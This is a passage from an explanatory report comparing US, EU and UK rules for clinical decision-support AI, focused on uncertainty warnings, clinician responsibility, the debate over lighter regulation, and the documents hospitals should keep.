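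ONC dropped part of its original plan. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* describes a proposal to remove 34 of 60 certification criteria, while the final rule removes 14 and revises seven. ONC still removed the AI provisions, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments on them opposed removal.

A federal nondiscrimination rule still requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination caused by tools that support decisions about patients. This gives hospitals a reason to compare missed errors across patient groups, but the rule does not set a minimum accuracy for warnings.

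### EU medical device law and the AI Act

The EU has no exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, so an outside body must assess it before sale. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in class III, the highest. Software that only stores, sends or searches records is usually not a medical device.

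The amoxicillin suggestion would therefore probably count as a medical device in the EU, even if it offered two options and linked to the guideline. The deterioration alert would count as one too, probably in a higher class. The regulation requires manufacturers to provide evidence of performance and tell users about limits and remaining risks, but doesn't specifically require a measure of uncertainty for each answer.

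The AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. Three of its articles bear directly on warnings:

| Article | What the developer must do | What this could mean for a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 13, information to users | Give instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for specific groups. Enable users to interpret the output. | State how often marked and unmarked answers are wrong |
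| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override it | Show what the software checked, and let clinicians dismiss the warning |
| 15, accuracy | Achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and declare the measures used | Report sensitivity and positive predictive value, not only the model's exam score |

Article 14 comes closest to requiring information about individual answers, because a clinician can hardly oversee a system without some way to spot doubtful outputs. The Act does not specify how to provide this, so a confidence score, a list of missing facts or a link to the evidence might each be enough, depending on the risk.

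These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU adopted a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July. It postpones the high-risk duties that were due to begin in August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

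- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems. The Act's list of these includes systems that triage emergency patients.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices.

Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the language model behind a warning might be such a change, so a hospital should ask how the developer would classify an update.

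The Act's relationship with medical device law could still change. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* describes a European Parliament position from March 2026 that would have moved medical devices and other products into a part of the Act with far fewer direct duties. The final text does this only for machinery. According to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*, the European Commission can now limit how the Act applies to medical devices where device law already contains similar requirements. Developers may eventually have to produce fewer duplicate documents, but they can't yet know which ones they could drop.

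The European Parliament also reports a narrower definition of "safety component". This matters more for AI built into another product than for decision support software that is itself a device.

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that another amendment widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This could help developers test their warnings, because they need sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find out whether a confidence score is less reliable for some groups of patients.

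### The United Kingdom and the World Health Organization

The UK also has binding medical device regulations, but its most relevant statements about uncertainty are in guidance. In 2021 the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the FDA and Health Canada published *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*. Under its ten principles, developers should tell users about known limitations and performance in relevant subgroups, and consider how well the clinician and the AI perform together instead of testing the model alone. A test of the amoxicillin marker should therefore measure prescriptions as well as AUROC.

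England has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log and a reasoned safety case. The log for a warning should include at least three hazards: a missed error, a false alarm that leads someone to change a correct decision, and a warning that never reaches the screen.

The World Health Organization's 2024 *Guidance on large multi-modal models* warns about automation bias and recommends independent audits after a model's large-scale release, with published results broken down by, for example, age, race or disability. The guidance advises governments and developers, and has legal force only where a country adopts it.

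### The clinician's responsibility

All of these regimes leave the treatment decision with a clinician. Under US law, exempt software must be intended to support the clinician's own judgement. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assign oversight to people with suitable training, competence and authority.

A doctor who signs a wrong prescription is responsible for it even if a model suggested it. A warning can make the doctor's position worse, because the software may record that the doctor saw the warning and dismissed it. If the software marks half of its answers as doubtful, it creates many such records while giving the doctor little help, which does more to shift blame from the developer to the doctor than to prevent errors.

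The US exemption depends on whether the software is designed to let clinicians review its reasons. It does not require developers to show that clinicians do so, and a link to the evidence may meet the legal criterion even if nobody opens it. The FDA notes that developers may need usability testing in some cases, but experiments on automation bias are a reason to test in every case.

Each party should be responsible for what it can control. A clinician can check a marked claim if the software shows where to look and the clinician has time. Only the developer can explain why the signal missed a type of error, and only the hospital can ensure that the alert limit, staffing and training make the check feasible. Contracts and safety policies should state these duties, because "the clinician remains responsible" is too general to assign any of them.

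### The case for lighter rules

The main argument for lighter rules is that paperwork delays useful tools without making them safer. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) concludes that the 2026 guidance lets developers sell more products without FDA review. That could help with language models, which suppliers may replace before a lengthy review ends. A developer that finds a better way to mark doubtful answers can also release it sooner.

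The FDA's exemption also encourages developers to show their sources and point out missing data, both of which help clinicians. Developers who do so have a better chance of avoiding device regulation. If a rule treated every doubt marker as a device, some developers might leave the markers out.

ONC makes a similar argument about source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC found that clinicians rarely opened the information during care and that compliance discouraged investment. ONC also considers the safety of algorithms a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. The US government estimates that HTI-5 will save $1.55 billion, which Pennic explains is the present value of $108.1 million a year in perpetuity. The estimate covers the whole rule, so it does not show how much the AI provisions cost.

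The FDA exempts many of the same tools, which weakens ONC's case. From 28 December, a drug suggestion in the health record that meets the FDA's four criteria for exemption will not need a federal list of source attributes either. Neither agency will then require its developer to publish how many errors the uncertainty marker misses. Epic's first sepsis model shows the danger, since hospitals adopted it widely before an independent study exposed its weaknesses.

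Opponents of the change also dispute who the attributes were for. In a letter to ONC, the California Attorney General (2026) compared them to a nutrition label. Nonalgorithmic argues that their real readers were hospital purchasing and safety teams, so low use at the bedside shows little about their value. This answers ONC's first point well. A narrower rule could have dropped the clinical display but still required developers to give hospitals the information.

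Nonalgorithmic supports its case for outside checks with records from WISeR, a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, the government sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and human review raised the total to 84%, so reviewers approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The AI was not necessarily wrong in those cases, because it may have passed uncertain requests to people as intended. Even so, the example shows that records of human review contain information missing from a supplier's accuracy figure.

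The source attributes required developers to disclose tests but could not ensure that the tests were good or reflected local patients. Removing the attributes therefore takes away information more than proof that warnings work.

On balance, lighter rules are reasonable for low-risk suggestions that a doctor has time to check, provided someone measures the errors. They are hard to justify for urgent alerts. The US system broadly follows this division, but it leaves hospitals to measure the errors of exempt tools. A large academic hospital may be able to do this, but a small rural one may lack both reviewers and the bargaining power to get the data from its supplier.

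### Documents to keep

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and request them again with every model update. Warnings require more specific documentation, because a good model can still give poor warnings. The table uses the amoxicillin marker as an example, with invented details.

| Document | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Users, patients, setting and excluded uses | For doctors treating adults with mild pneumonia in clinics. Not for emergencies or pregnant patients. |
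| Label protocol | How reviewers decide whether an answer is wrong and how serious the error is | Two pharmacists compare each suggestion with a named guideline, without seeing the marker. A third settles disagreements. |
| Calibration by subgroup | Stated confidence, observed accuracy and number of labelled answers for each group | Separate results for patients over 80 and those with kidney disease. Groups with too few answers carry the note "not established". |
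| Threshold rationale | Cost ratio, expected response and number of warnings, with the names of those who agreed to them | The committee accepts ten false alarms for each correct warning, so the threshold is 9%. |
| User testing | How clinicians respond to right and wrong answers, each with and without a marker | Doctors prescribe for test patients, and reviewers count both corrected errors and good prescriptions that doctors changed. |
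| Monitoring plan | Samples, model version, responsible person and withdrawal rules | Reviewers check marked and unmarked answers every month. The chief pharmacist can switch the marker off. |

The intended use comes first because it largely determines whether the software is a medical device. It also has to match how people use the tool. If emergency doctors start using the clinic marker for patients with septic shock, the hospital should stop that use or treat the marker as a tool for urgent decisions.

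The developer should supply the first version of each document, including the test results behind it. The hospital needs its own calibration figures, threshold and monitoring plan, because its patients and staff differ from those in the developer's tests. If the developer won't disclose how it labelled errors, the hospital cannot interpret the accuracy figures and should label a local sample before turning on the warning.

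Every document should state the date and the exact versions of the model and prompt. When the model or prompt changes, the hospital can see which results still apply and which tests to repeat.
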